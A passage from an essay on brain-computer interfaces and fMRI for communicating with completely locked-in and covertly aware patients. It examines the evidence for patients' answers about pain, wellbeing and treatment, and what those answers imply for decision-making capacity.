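Before most spelling sessions, the researchers tested whether he could match the tones, and they usually went ahead if he got 80% right. He matched 4,936 of 5,700 targets (86.6%) in the tests that preceded spelling, but he produced nothing intelligible on 63 of the 107 days when he went on to use the speller. His accuracy with the tones was only weakly correlated with how intelligible his spelling was afterwards (0.28, where 1 would be perfect).

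This is a rare direct comparison between a checkable test and free communication in the same patient on the same day. Part of the gap arises because each letter requires several correct answers. If choosing a letter takes five yes-or-no decisions and each is right 87% of the time, only about half the letters will be right. A single yes could therefore have been fairly reliable even on a day when his spelling was gibberish.

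But he may also have become tired, or lost track of the letters, after passing the test. With the speller, it was clear that something had gone wrong. If the researchers had instead asked him yes-or-no questions about pain on those 63 days, the answers would have looked normal.

### What one patient says about the theory

Silvoni and colleagues, who include Birbaumer, argue that a single patient who first learned to use an interface after becoming completely locked in would disprove the extinction theory. The man with the implant nearly meets this condition. He had never before controlled a tone with his nerve cells, although he already knew the speller's arrangement of letters from the eye-movement version. Silvoni and colleagues think he learned a new skill and that the theory needs reformulating.

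He had been without communication for only about four months when he first succeeded, whereas Patient F had been completely locked in for years. If intention fades slowly, the man who succeeded may have learned before his faded. One success so soon after the loss of eye movement can't rule out that intention fades.

It is also uncertain whether he was completely locked in. Recordings still showed small differences between his eye movements for yes and for no, but detecting them took tens of trials, too many for practical use. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledged that more sensitive measurements might reveal some remaining control. This hardly mattered to his family, who had no other way to reach him, but it matters more for the theory, which depends on there being no movement at all.

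### An EEG case in Texas

Liu, Racz and colleagues (2025) knew of only one published study in which a completely locked-in patient had communicated through a brain-computer interface, the 2022 implant case. In *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient*, they wanted to find out whether EEG could make this possible without surgery.

Their patient was a 58-year-old man with ALS who lived at home in Texas. He lost the use of his eye tracker in 2020, and for a few years he answered by moving his eyebrows, eyes or cheeks. By March 2024 his team could find no muscle that he controlled, although no doctor had formally diagnosed him as completely locked-in.

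In three training sessions, he watched his own EEG on a screen and tried to "make it noisy" or "make it clean", using whatever mental strategy worked. In four further sessions, he answered questions by making it noisy for yes or clean for no, while a tone indicated the program's current estimate of his answer. As with tennis and rest, he only had to let his brain activity return to its normal level to answer no, so a no could also mean that he was not responding.

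The checkable questions tested general knowledge, such as whether a year has 1,000 days. His results were at chance in the first and last sessions and above chance in the middle two, where the researchers measured a Cohen's kappa above 0.20. Kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When yes and no are equally common, a kappa of 0.20 means about 60% correct.

Scoring "above chance" is also weak evidence here, because Liu and colleagues set the chance level by shuffling the correct answers 10,000 times and taking the average score. A patient who was guessing would beat that average about half the time, so two sessions out of four is roughly what guessing would produce. They should have compared his score with the top 5% of the shuffled scores.

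### Thirteen answers about his needs

The man did much better on what the researchers called assistive questions, about his comfort and care. He answered 13 of these in three sessions. The researchers applied a decision threshold afterwards and counted 80% of his answers as correct in the first session and 100% in the other two, or 12 out of 13 overall. Together, his answers in the last session indicated that he was uncomfortable, had back pain and wanted a lower-back massage.

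Nobody knew the correct answers beforehand. After each question, his caretaker rated how confident they were in his response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as correct. If someone had known the answers, a score of 12 out of 13 would be strong evidence, since a guesser would score that high less than once in 500 attempts.

That measures whether an answer was believable, and both yes and no can be believable answers to a question about comfort. A man who has lain still for years may well have back pain, so a yes sounds right, but if the program had returned a no, the caretaker might have thought he was having a good day. If the caretaker would have accepted eight in ten random answers, about ten of 13 random answers would have been counted as correct.

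The order of the questions made this worse, because in the last two of these sessions each question depended on the previous answer. Once the program had reported that he was not comfortable, "Do you have pain in your back?" was a natural follow-up, and a yes was consistent with the earlier answers. An early mistake would have led to a different but equally coherent message.

In the final session he scored at chance on general-knowledge questions and perfectly on questions about his own needs. Liu and colleagues suggest that he tried harder when the questions mattered to him. This is plausible, since few people in his position would care about questions such as how many days there are in a year. But the researchers also scored the two kinds of question differently, and lenient scoring of the questions about his needs would produce the same pattern.

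They could have told these explanations apart by asking personal questions with checkable answers, such as whether his brother had visited that morning. The caretaker could also have written down the expected answer before the program announced its own. The man died in September 2024, so nobody can now run these tests with him.

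## Asking about pain and wellbeing

In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, Monti and colleagues proposed asking patients like the 22-year-old man whether they were in pain, to help doctors decide whether to give painkillers. According to Graham, the many possible sources of pain for these patients include pressure sores, deformed joints, muscle spasms and the daily strain of being washed, fed and dressed by other people. Monti and colleagues did not get to ask the man, but two years later Owen's group asked another patient.

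### Scott Routley's answer

Scott Routley was 26 when his car collided with a police cruiser in Ontario in December 1999. A neurologist saw him every year afterwards and always diagnosed the vegetative state, according to *New research raises the unsettling possibility* in Maclean's. His parents thought he was responding to them by blinking and by raising a thumb for "positives". Owen first scanned him in February 2012. Routley correctly answered questions about himself, and when Owen's team asked whether he was in pain, they interpreted his answer as no.

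The public heard about this in November 2012 from the BBC's *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'*. The headline quotes a full sentence, but Routley had only answered no. Bryan Young, his neurologist for a decade, told the BBC that the scans overturned all the earlier bedside assessments. Later bedside assessments still suggested he was vegetative, so they gave no independent support for his answer.

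The published evidence for the answer is thin. Neither that article nor the BBC's *Finding a voice for the brain injured* reports how many scans his "no" was based on, how closely they matched his localizers, or whether he was taking painkillers. Owen and his colleague Davinia Fernández-Espejo covered the case in a 2013 review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. Their table lists the pain question once, and for the answer they cite the second BBC article, which contains no scan data.

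Graham writes that the patient correctly answered twelve questions over several sessions, and counts the question about pain among them. That answer and the one about whether he likes hockey can't be checked, which leaves about ten that can, enough to support an accuracy of at least 74%. If his doctor had put the chance of pain at 30% beforehand, a single no at 74% accuracy would lower it to 13% by Bayes' rule. Graham also says that the patient denied pain "repeatedly". Three independent noes would lower the chance to about 2%, so it matters a good deal whether Owen's team asked him once or several times.

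Some British specialists doubted that Routley had been vegetative. *A Scuffle In The Coma Ward*, by Neuroskeptic, quotes their editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, where they complained that the BBC's documentary had not explained how doctors reached the original diagnoses. The film also showed one patient raising his thumb when his mother asked him a question. Walsh, Simmonds and colleagues (2013), who included Young and Owen, objected in *Panorama responds to editorial on fMRI for vegetative and minimally conscious states* that the critics had judged two patients from an hour of television.

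Young had examined Routley in person for ten years, which is stronger evidence than a few seconds of film. But Routley's parents had also watched him for years, and the scans supported their belief that he was aware. The thumb might have been useful either way, because researchers could have asked him about pain in the scanner and again at the bedside while watching his hand, then compared the answers. Owen and others later did much the same with the eye movements of the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome. Neither the BBC nor Maclean's describes such a comparison for Routley, who died in September 2013.

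Later answers about pain have come mainly from paralysed patients without a severe brain injury, such as the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome and the man in Texas whose answers indicated back pain. One reason is that, according to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, only a handful of research institutions in the world scan patients for covert awareness. The intensive-care project described in *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury* includes exploring bedside communication with selected patients, which might eventually let staff ask about pain within days of an injury.

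### What a no could mean

Even if the analysts read Routley's "no" correctly, it applied only to the moment he was asked, when he was lying still in a scanner. A patient with stiff hips may be comfortable lying down but in severe pain when nurses lift him into a chair.

| What a patient's no might mean | What could help to find out |
|---|---|
| Nothing hurts now | Ask at other times of day |
| Nothing hurts in this position | Ask at the bedside after staff have turned or seated him |
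| His painkillers are working | Ask shortly before the next dose |
| It hurts, but not enough to mention | Ask "Does anything hurt, even a little?" |
| He thought the question was about something else | Ask about one part of the body at a time |
| He meant yes, and the analysts read no | Repeat the question among others with known answers |

The third possibility, that the patient isn't in pain because his painkillers are working, is easy to overlook. A doctor who takes "no" to mean that he doesn't need the drugs may stop them, and the pain could return.

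A patient may also understand the question and still give a misleading answer. People often tell their families that they are fine when they are not, and a patient who knows his mother is listening might do the same. He might also say no because his last dose of pain medication made him drowsy and he fears that a yes will bring another. Asking him without his family present would help with the first problem, but he would still have little privacy because he needs several researchers and a scanner to answer.

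A yes to a question about pain is just as hard to interpret. The patient may have a sore heel, but he may also be cold or have a full bladder, and he has no separate signal for those. He may mean that he is grieving. He may have pain from damaged nerves, in which case a doctor may find nothing wrong where it hurts. Or he may be tired of the scanner and hope that a yes will end the session.

Asking about one part of the body at a time helps here too, but it doesn't show how bad the pain is. Three yes-or-no questions can place the pain on an eight-level scale. The first is whether the pain is in the upper half of the scale, and each of the next two halves the remaining range. But if each answer is right 90% of the time, all three will be right only 73% of the time. At the 12 minutes per answer that Graham reports, the three answers would take 36 minutes, and the patient may be in pain throughout.

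Asking about pain on days with and without pain relief could partly test whether a patient's answers depend on pain, which changing the wording of the question can't do. Suppose a patient's doctors don't know whether a mild, non-sedating painkiller helps him. They give him the drug before physiotherapy on four of eight days, chosen at random, and a placebo on the other four. Neither the patient nor the analysts know which he got. If his answers are yes on exactly the four days without the drug, the probability of that match by chance is one in 70. This would be good evidence that something the drug relieves, most likely pain, was affecting his answers.

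The test could also fail because the drug might not work on his kind of pain. It would take eight sessions, which is too many for a hospital that has to book a scanner but perhaps not for a team with an EEG cap. The doctors could justify withholding the drug on four days only if they were truly unsure that it helped.

### Grimaces and brain scans

Most patients will never be able to answer questions through brain recordings, so staff judge their pain by watching them. The Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, designed for patients with disorders of consciousness, gives up to three points each for movement, voice and facial expression. A patient who pulls a hand away, groans and grimaces scores higher than one who lies still. A nurse can complete the scale in a minute and repeat it as often as necessary, for example before and after turning the patient.

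This could correct a misleading "no" about a single moment. If a man answered "no" in the scanner but grimaces whenever someone straightens his left leg, the nurse should go by the grimace and examine the leg. It can't correct a false "no" from a man whose face doesn't move, because he will score low however much he hurts. It also can't show whether a man who grimaces feels anything. Owen and colleagues explain that grimacing and crying in the vegetative state are thought to arise mainly from the brainstem and parts of the cortex that survive the injury, so they may be reflexes.

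Researchers have also looked directly for signs of pain in brain activity. In a 2002 study that Owen and colleagues describe, Laureys and others gave strong electric shocks to 15 vegetative patients. In all 15, the shocks activated the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex, where signals from the body first reach the cortex. No patient showed significant activity in a wider set of areas, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, that responded in every healthy volunteer. The patients' primary somatosensory cortex also appeared to be cut off from these other areas.

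Researchers commonly take this to mean that the signal arrived but the patient did not feel it. Pistoia, Sacco and colleagues (2016), in *Disorders of Consciousness: Painless or Painful Conditions?*, conclude from imaging and EEG studies that the perception of pain increases with the level of consciousness. That is well supported for groups, but it helps much less with Routley, because his diagnosis put him in the group that supposedly feels little, while his answers were evidence that he didn't belong there. Although none of the 15 patients had the wider response, up to about 18% of similar patients could still have it. That is close to the share of vegetative patients who imagined tennis on command in 2010.

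Graham argues that patients with cognitive motor dissociation can probably feel pain. Awareness and pain both seem to require working connections between the primary areas and the rest of the cortex. Minimally conscious patients, who are aware at least some of the time, also seem able to feel pain. This inference from other patients is reasonable and justifies giving an aware patient an anaesthetic before a painful procedure without asking him anything.

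However, scanning a patient's response to a shock cannot replace asking him whether he is in pain. The scan can show that his brain processes pain from a shock to the arm, but not whether his hip hurts today. If he answers yes, a weak response to the shock wouldn't disprove it, since nerve damage can cause lasting pain in a part of the body that barely responds to touch.

### Whether to give the stronger drug

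Suppose a man already gets paracetamol, and his doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that he is still in considerable pain. She could add an opioid such as morphine, which would relieve the pain but would also make him drowsy and constipated and might slow his breathing. Brain recordings let her read his yes-or-no answers correctly 80% of the time.

To compare the two possible mistakes, she has to measure their harm on the same scale. For example, a week of untreated pain might count as 20 units of harm, and a week of the drug's side effects as 8, whether or not he is in pain. These numbers are invented, and his sister might choose others. With these numbers, the drug is worth giving if the chance that he is in pain, multiplied by 20, is more than 8, so the chance must be above 40%.

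At 30%, the doctor should not give the opioid without further evidence. If she asked 100 such patients, the results would be:

| | Answer read as yes | Answer read as no |
|---|---|---|
| In pain (30 patients) | 24 | 6 |
| Not in pain (70 patients) | 14 | 56 |
| Chance of pain after the answer | 63% | 10% |

She gives the drug after a yes, which raises the chance of pain above 40%, and withholds it after a no, which lowers the chance well below that. Withholding the drug from everyone without asking would cause an average of 6 units of harm per patient. Asking first reduces the average to about 4.2, because the relief of 24 patients who would have gone untreated outweighs the needless sedation of 14 others. If she could see which patients were in pain, the average would fall to 2.4. An unreliable channel can therefore be well worth using, even though more than a third of the yeses are wrong.

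The most worrying cases are the six patients who were in pain but whose answers came out as no. At first they are no worse off than if nobody had asked, since the doctor would not have given the drug anyway. But if staff write "denies pain" in a patient's notes and stop checking, he can be left in pain for months. False yeses are easier to notice, because a doctor who sees a patient sleeping all day on morphine has a reason to reconsider.

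Less disruptive steps are justified at a much lower chance of pain. If checking the man's skin and changing his position causes half a unit of disturbance and would spare him 10 units of pain, staff should do it whenever the chance of pain is above 5%. They should therefore do it even if he answers no, and they don't need a scan to decide. His answer is useful only when the treatment has serious drawbacks.

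The doctor's choice also depends on how well the drug works. If it would relieve only half of the pain, the threshold doubles to 80%, and even a yes isn't enough to justify giving it. She might do better to ask again, or to try a local injection that numbs the painful joint and leaves him awake.

Sedation can also make communication with these patients less reliable. Suppose the opioid lowers the accuracy of the answers from 80% to 60%. A week later the doctor asks whether the patient is still in pain, thinking there is a 30% chance that the drug has failed. A no lowers that chance to 22%, compared with 10% at the earlier accuracy.

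If the patient rests to answer no, drowsiness from the opioid will look exactly like pain relief. His doctor might then continue a dose that has made him unable to report his pain without relieving it. Before believing the no, she should ask a few questions whose correct answer is yes. If those also come out as no, he is probably too drowsy to answer, and she still doesn't know whether he is in pain.

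### A life that nobody has described

A patient can be free of pain and still be miserable. Graham thinks patients with cognitive motor dissociation may suffer from being ignored, from overhearing conversations they can't join, and from sensing how unhappy they have made their families. He also mentions patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who can develop hallucinations, anxiety or depression during long stays in intensive care.

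Many philosophers, doctors and members of the public regard such a life as clearly not worth living, but Graham argues that anyone who thinks death would be better for these patients has to show it, because letting someone die normally harms them. Intuition isn't enough, he says, because healthy people are bad at judging lives like these. People with serious disabilities often report a good quality of life where outsiders expect a terrible one. One reason is that healthy people imagining paralysis think about what they would lose and overlook what would stay the same. They also underestimate how much they would adapt.

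The argument gives a convincing reason to distrust intuition, but it does much less to establish what these patients' lives are like, which Graham acknowledges remains unclear. Where the burden of proof should fall also depends on the decision being made. When deciding whether to end a life, it may be right to assume that the life is worth living until someone shows otherwise. For daily care, it is safer to assume that the patient may be suffering and look for the cause.

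Graham then considers what wellbeing might consist of, and this affects which questions are worth asking. On a hedonist view, a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain, so a researcher could learn something from "Do you feel good at the moment?" Some direct evidence suggests that these patients can feel pleasure. Fiacconi and Owen told jokes to two patients diagnosed as vegetative and measured tiny movements in their faces. In one of them, a muscle used in smiling was more active after jokes than after ordinary sentences, and a muscle used in frowning was less active. This patient had also followed commands in a scanner. The response to jokes would be hard to explain if the patient understood nothing, though brief amusement does not show that the patient's life is happy.

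On a desire-based view, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. By that standard these patients' prospects seem hopeless, since a man who wanted a career and a family has lost both. Graham replies that an unfulfilled wish may no longer matter once the person has stopped having it. A child who hoped to eat ice cream every day as an adult is no worse off if he grows up and no longer cares to. Severely ill people often change their goals, and a patient might now care most about music and visits from his sister. But he may still want everything he wanted before, and because he can't speak, someone has to ask him.

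Other philosophers hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. On that view, even a perfectly reliable yes to "Are you happy?" would not show that a patient's life is going well. But Graham doubts that someone who reports a good quality of life could be better off dead.

Hardly anyone has published results from asking brain-injured patients about their wellbeing. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for Owen's book *Into the Gray Zone* says that many such patients claim to be satisfied with their quality of life. It doesn't give a number, but the number must be small because so few patients have answered any questions at all.

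### Surveys of people who can still use their eyes

Locked-in patients can answer such questions with their eyes, and their answers are surprisingly positive. Graham describes a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues in which 72% of 65 locked-in people said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their social participation.

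The researchers had invited 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Of these, 91 replied, and the researchers excluded 26 who had not answered the questions about quality of life. Of the remaining 65, 47 were happy and 18 were unhappy, which leaves 103 invited members whose happiness is unknown. The share of happy people among all 168 could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 were unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Neither extreme is likely, but a depressed person has less reason to spend an afternoon spelling out answers to a questionnaire, so the 72% found among the 65 is probably too high.

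There are other reasons for caution. People who join an association probably have more support than those who don't. A person who can move only their eyes also usually needs someone to write down their answers. If that is their wife, they may not want to say that life with her is unbearable.

A second survey followed 39 locked-in people for six years, and nearly three-quarters of them reported a stable or better quality of life at the end. How severely disabled they were at the start did not predict how they felt later. People whose health had worsened, for example because they had developed chronic pain or needed a feeding tube, did not report a significantly different quality of life from the rest. With only 39 people, the survey could have missed a fairly large effect, and it included only those who had survived and were willing to answer again. Still, the results suggest that at least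 some people find life in this condition bearable for years.

Graham expects locked-in patients to suffer more, if anything, than patients with cognitive motor dissociation, because locked-in patients fully understand what they have lost. But they can tell someone when they are thirsty, argue with their children and ask for the window to be opened. Being able to communicate may be a large part of why they are happy. The surveys can't show how they would feel without it, because someone who couldn't communicate couldn't have filled in the questionnaire.

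Owen told Maclean's that the rare patients who recover from the vegetative state typically complain of having had no control over little things, such as when the lights went off or whether a relative left hockey on the television for 12 hours a day. Routley had answered that he enjoyed watching hockey, and a nurse trying to help might have taken that as a reason to leave it on all day.

Questions such as "Do you want the television off now?" would suit an unreliable channel much better than "Are you happy?" The patient can answer without weighing his whole life, and someone can act on the answer immediately. If the analysts misread it, he misses part of a game on television, and the nurse can ask again the next day. Owen had similar questions in mind for Routley, about what entertainment he wanted and when he would like staff to wash and feed him.

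## Asking about treatment and the wish to live

A nurse who misreads a man's answer about the television can correct the mistake the next day, but misreading his answer about whether to restart his heart could kill him. Doctors normally respect a refusal of treatment, even one they disagree with, if the patient has decision-making capacity. Before acting on a decoded refusal, they would have to find out whether the man could make that decision.

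Patients with cognitive motor dissociation are usually presumed unable to make their own treatment decisions. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, a surrogate, typically a relative, decides for them because their injuries make their capacity uncertain and their limited communication makes it hard to assess. *Empowering the voiceless. Disorders of consciousness, neuroimaging and supported decision-making* argues that the presumption is no longer self-evident, since a few of these patients have answered questions.

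### Four abilities

The standard criteria for capacity are understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. They apply to one decision at a time, so a patient may be able to choose between two painkillers but not to weigh up brain surgery. Doctors usually assess capacity in an interview where the patient describes the treatment and explains the choice in their own words.

Expressing a choice is the easiest ability to show with yes-or-no answers. Weijer, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury*, regard this ability as already demonstrated in patients. But a choice about treatment also has to last long enough for someone to act on it, and researchers have rarely asked a brain-injured patient the same question on several days.

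Understanding means grasping what the illness is, what the treatment does and what may go wrong. A doctor can explain these facts and then check the patient's answers to questions about them, so a yes-or-no channel can test understanding fairly well. But the test is easier than an interview. A patient who couldn't name a single risk of an operation might still answer yes to "Could you bleed?" because it sounds likely. Questions whose correct answer is no therefore need to sound as plausible as those whose correct answer is yes.

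Appreciation means accepting that the facts apply to oneself. A man may understand that people with his injury rarely walk again and still believe that he will. Weijer and colleagues say that a patient appreciates a choice if he can identify the consequences of both accepting and refusing. They suggest that this depends on simpler abilities, such as knowing where and when he is, relating medical information to himself, and putting events in order. Yes-or-no questions can test each of these abilities.

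Reasoning means using the facts to reach a choice that fits what one cares about. The face-and-house puzzles test whether a patient can draw a logical conclusion, but the answers have no serious consequences for the patient. A doctor can ask which choice would suit a person with a given aim, and that question has a correct answer. It is much harder to find out whether the patient reasoned that way about his own treatment.

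### The reason behind a no

Suppose a man answers no when his doctor asks whether he wants to go on a ventilator. He may find his life unbearable. He may think the ventilator will hurt, that his family will have to pay for it, or that he is getting better and won't need it. If he could speak, he might mention the money in passing, and the doctor could tell him insurance covers it.

With a yes-or-no channel, the doctor has to think of the patient's reason herself. If she lists eight and the right one is among them, three questions can identify it. She can also ask, "Is there a reason I haven't mentioned?" She would learn from a yes that she had missed a reason, but not what it was.

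Appreciation raises the same difficulty. If the man answers yes to "Do you expect to walk again?", he may be denying his injury, expressing religious faith, or hoping for a recovery he knows is unlikely. A psychiatrist would want to know which before deciding that he lacked capacity.

*Mosaic Decisionmaking and Reemergent Agency after Severe Brain Injury* (Fins, 2018) describes how Nancy Worthen faced this problem at home with her daughter Maggie, the woman in New York whose responses in the scanner came one place late. Maggie later learned to answer questions by moving her left eye up or down. Nancy was reluctant to ask whether Maggie's quality of life was good enough. Maggie could answer only the questions Nancy chose, and Nancy didn't know which ones Maggie wanted to be asked. Nancy had once mistaken Maggie's movements for anger or pain, when Maggie only wanted to go back to bed.

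A late or missing response is also ambiguous. Fins points out that a patient may respond late because they are weighing the choice, or may not respond because they would rather not. Both are more likely with a question about dying than with one about a father's name, so scans may be hardest to read for the patients who take the question most seriously.

### Taking capacity apart

The philosopher Andrew Peterson and his colleagues argued in 2013 that doctors could, in principle, use brain recordings to assess a patient's capacity to make decisions. Weijer and colleagues, who include Peterson, propose that researchers first use psychological tests adapted for the scanner to assess the mental abilities that any medical decision requires, such as memory and a sense of time. Researchers would then ask about the particular decision.

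A direct reply, *Interface Cannot Replace Interlocution* (2013), calls this idea reductionist. There is a good case for that criticism, because someone can have the parts of an ability without having the whole. A man may know what year it is, remember what a doctor told him and put events in order, yet fail to take in that he could die.

That is a strong objection to the first step on its own, but a weaker one to the second, which tests the abilities together on the real decision. Any interview also samples only some of what a person can do, so even a psychiatrist who spends 40 minutes with a talkative patient has to infer the rest.

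Still, an interviewer can follow up an odd remark, and the patient can ask what the interviewer meant. In *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked‑In?*, van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026) studied locked-in people's own accounts and argue that a focus on speed and accuracy misses much of the richness of human communication. In a capacity assessment, the part missed is often the evidence needed to judge capacity. Nobody thought to test whether the man was worried about money, but the subject might have come up by chance in a conversation.

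Weijer and colleagues cite several other critics who go further, holding that nobody can evaluate a patient's capacity to make decisions when the patient can only say yes or no and can't ask questions. If they are right, no answer could justify an end-of-life decision, however accurately the analysts decoded it.

This position may exclude people because of how they communicate rather than how they think. *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity in Patients with Communication Impairments* (2016) makes a similar point about patients who can't take part in the usual interview. A patient who meets all four criteria but can't prove it loses the right to decide, and somebody who may know his wishes poorly decides for him. The critics are probably right about what present methods can establish for end-of-life choices, but that doesn't mean the patient's answer should count for nothing.

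### Ten questions about restarting a heart

Weijer and colleagues mention resuscitation as something one might want to ask about. Suppose a man was injured in a car accident three years ago, and his doctor wants to know whether staff should try to restart his heart if it stops. She explains that they would press hard on his chest and might give electric shocks. This often fails, it can break ribs, and survivors may have further brain damage. Without it, he would die. She then asks him:

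| Question | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| If your heart stopped, could staff try to restart it? | Yes | Understanding |
| Would that be certain to work? | No | Understanding |
| Could it break your ribs? | Yes | Understanding |
| If nobody tried, would you survive? | No | Understanding |
| Is this plan for another patient? | No | Appreciation |
| Could it leave you more disabled than you are now? | Yes | Appreciation |
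| Has your heart already stopped today? | No | Appreciation |
| Would refusing suit someone who wants to live as long as possible? | No | Reasoning |
| Would refusing suit someone who fears brain damage more than death? | Yes | Reasoning |
| Do you want staff to try to restart your heart? | Only he knows | Choice |

If the analysts decode each answer correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting all ten answers right. So even a man who understood everything and had a firm wish would have at least one answer misread about 65% of the time.

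Repeating questions makes the answers more reliable but takes more time. The table below compares taking the majority of several answers with asking each question in two opposite wordings and starting again whenever the two answers conflict. The faster pace, 5.6 minutes an answer, is what Weijer and colleagues expected from healthy volunteers counting words. The slower pace, 12 minutes an answer, is Graham's figure for patients.

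| Method | Scans | Chance that all ten results are right | Time at 5.6 minutes | Time at 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 10 | 35% | 56 minutes | 2 hours |
| Majority of three | 30 | 75% | 2 hours 48 minutes | 6 hours |
| Opposite wordings until they agree | About 24 | 88% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Majority of five | 50 | 92% | 4 hours 40 minutes | 10 hours |

Asking each question in two opposite wordings works better than taking the majority of three answers, and with fewer scans, because it uses extra scans only when the two answers conflict. But at five answers a session, even this method would take about five sessions. The man would then show on Monday that he understood the risks and on Friday that he wanted to refuse. To have capacity, he must have the facts in mind when he chooses, so the doctor would have to repeat some of the questions on Friday.

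### Where to set the pass mark

Weijer and colleagues planned to try something like this on 20 healthy volunteers. For each medical scenario, they would ask ten questions about understanding and appreciation, compare the decoded answers with what the volunteer said aloud, and count nine or more correct as a success. They assumed that 80% of volunteers would succeed, which is about what one would expect if each answer were right 92% of the time.

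Someone guessing would get nine or more out of ten yes-or-no questions right only about 1% of the time, so a pass mark of nine is a good way to identify people who aren't answering. It is much less useful for detecting that a patient has misunderstood one important thing.

If the doctor allows one mistake in the nine questions with known answers, to account for decoding errors, the man could pass despite a false belief that ought to disqualify him. Suppose he believes that restarting a heart always works but knows the other eight facts. At 90% decoding accuracy, he would pass 47% of the time, compared with 77% if he understood everything.

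The doctor would do better to look at which questions went wrong. He or she could ask the nine questions once, repeat twice any question whose answer came out wrong, and require both repeats to be right. A man who understood everything would pass 84% of the time, the man with the false belief 9%, and a guesser 1.5%. For a man who understood everything, this would take about 11 scans on average. Asking about his choice in opposite wordings until the answers agreed would add two or three more.

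When the man keeps answering the same question incorrectly, the doctor also learns what to explain again, as doctors do with patients who can speak. If he then answers correctly on another day, she has some evidence that he understood the correction.

The figure of 90% is generous for a brain-injured patient. The first nine answers show that he has the facts, but they can't show that he based his answer to the last question on them. He might answer all nine correctly and then choose because of a fear that none of them addressed.

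### Small choices first

Weijer and colleagues think the standard should depend on the stakes, and accept that brain recordings may be suitable only for low- and medium-stakes decisions. Fins takes a similar view, based on the ethicist James Drane's sliding scale for informed consent, under which patients have to show more understanding when the decision is more serious.

Under this approach, staff might first ask the man which music he wants, then whether to try a new painkiller, and later whether he wants an operation to loosen a stiff joint. He would have some control over his daily life long before anyone could agree about resuscitation. Staff would also learn how consistent his answers were.

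A sliding scale can be unfair if doctors raise the standard only when they dislike the answer. They can avoid this by fixing the standard before they ask. The objection that small choices are poor preparation for large ones is harder to answer. A patient's consistent preference for Bach over the radio shows a stable taste, but not whether he understands what dying means. Doctors could also never move beyond the small questions, leaving the patient to choose his music for ten years while others make every important decision.

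How easily a patient can reverse a choice may matter as much as how serious the choice is. A speaking patient who refuses resuscitation can change his mind at any time before his heart stops. A patient who can answer only through a scanner can't tell anyone unprompted that he has changed his mind, so his refusal stands until someone thinks to ask him again. Anyone who acted on that refusal would need to schedule the next session.

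Fins proposes a process he calls mosaic decision-making, in which the patient's answer is not decisive. Four people work towards a joint decision: the patient, the surrogate, a medical professional, and an advocate who has survived a brain injury or cared for someone who has. The patient can agree or object but does not have the full legal power to consent or refuse. The surrogate keeps a veto, though a court could override it.

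The veto keeps the man's current treatment in place. If his wife disagrees, his ventilator stays on even if he answers that he wants it switched off, and he doesn't get a risky operation even if he answers that he wants one. This is a sensible safeguard when his answers may be wrong, but it also lets one person overrule him when he already has the least control over his care.

Peterson called the model untenable in *A Critical Analysis of Joseph Fins’ Mosaic Decisionmaking* (2019). He objected to its legal framework and doubted that a mosaic was an adequate metaphor for a process meant to promote the patient's autonomy. The metaphor also hides a gap in the model, which doesn't specify how much weight to give the wish of a patient who lacks capacity. If he has capacity, his wish should settle the matter. Fins offers the model more as a way of thinking than as a set of rules, and worries that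 a doctor and an advocate might side against a relative who knows the patient best.

*Empowering the voiceless* discusses supported decision-making, which would help the patient decide instead of appointing someone to decide for him. This works well when a person can disagree with a helper. With a yes-or-no channel, the helper also writes the questions, so it is very hard to tell support from influence.

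### A man who wanted to stay

Kenny Quigley's family used his limited answers to help decide where he should live. He had a traumatic brain injury and lived in a group home in the United States. His mother, Elinor, and his wife were inclined to move him because they worried about the medical care. They asked him on different days whether he was happy there and whether he wanted to leave, and he kept answering that he was happy and wanted to stay. He also behaved as if he belonged there, turning his wheelchair towards his room and looking back at them, and they let him stay.

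Elinor told Fins that even if a person has only "an eighth of an idea" of what they want, that eighth is important. She had good evidence of what this patient wanted. The questions were asked in opposite forms, his answers stayed consistent, and his behavior matched them.

A patient who can answer only through a scanner can supply the first two, given enough sessions, but not the third, because he has no observable behavior. He would also understand a choice to move house better after living with the result, whereas nobody can learn from experience in this way after refusing resuscitation.

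### Whether to ask at all

A patient who is asked "Do you want us to keep you alive?" may conclude that his family is thinking of letting him die. If he could speak, he would ask why they wanted to know. In the scanner he can answer only yes or no, and he may lie awake worrying about the question for weeks afterwards.

Not asking can also harm him, because if he desperately wants treatment to stop or continue, the decision is left to people who may have guessed his wishes wrongly. Researchers could first ask whether he is willing to talk about his future treatment, and leave the subject alone that day if he says no or gives no clear answer. Nancy Worthen's discomfort came partly from her daughter's vulnerability, and she told Fins she would feel she was taking advantage of her daughter.

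The wording of a question can push a patient towards an answer. On the same day, he might sincerely answer no to "Do you want to go on suffering like this?" and yes to "Do you want to stay with your family?", and an observer could take these answers for opposite wishes. A fairer question names the treatment and what will happen with and without it.

The people who write the questions may not notice the slant. In surveys that Graham cites, 82% of health professionals and 64% of the public said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. Someone who thinks such a life isn't worth living may find the first wording natural.

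Asking "Do you want to live?" is also a poor substitute for asking about a treatment. In the survey of locked-in people, 72% said they were happy and 58% said they wouldn't want resuscitation if their heart stopped, but only 7% wished for euthanasia. Most of those who would refuse resuscitation were evidently not asking to die. A doctor who assumed that a happy patient would want resuscitation could easily be wrong.

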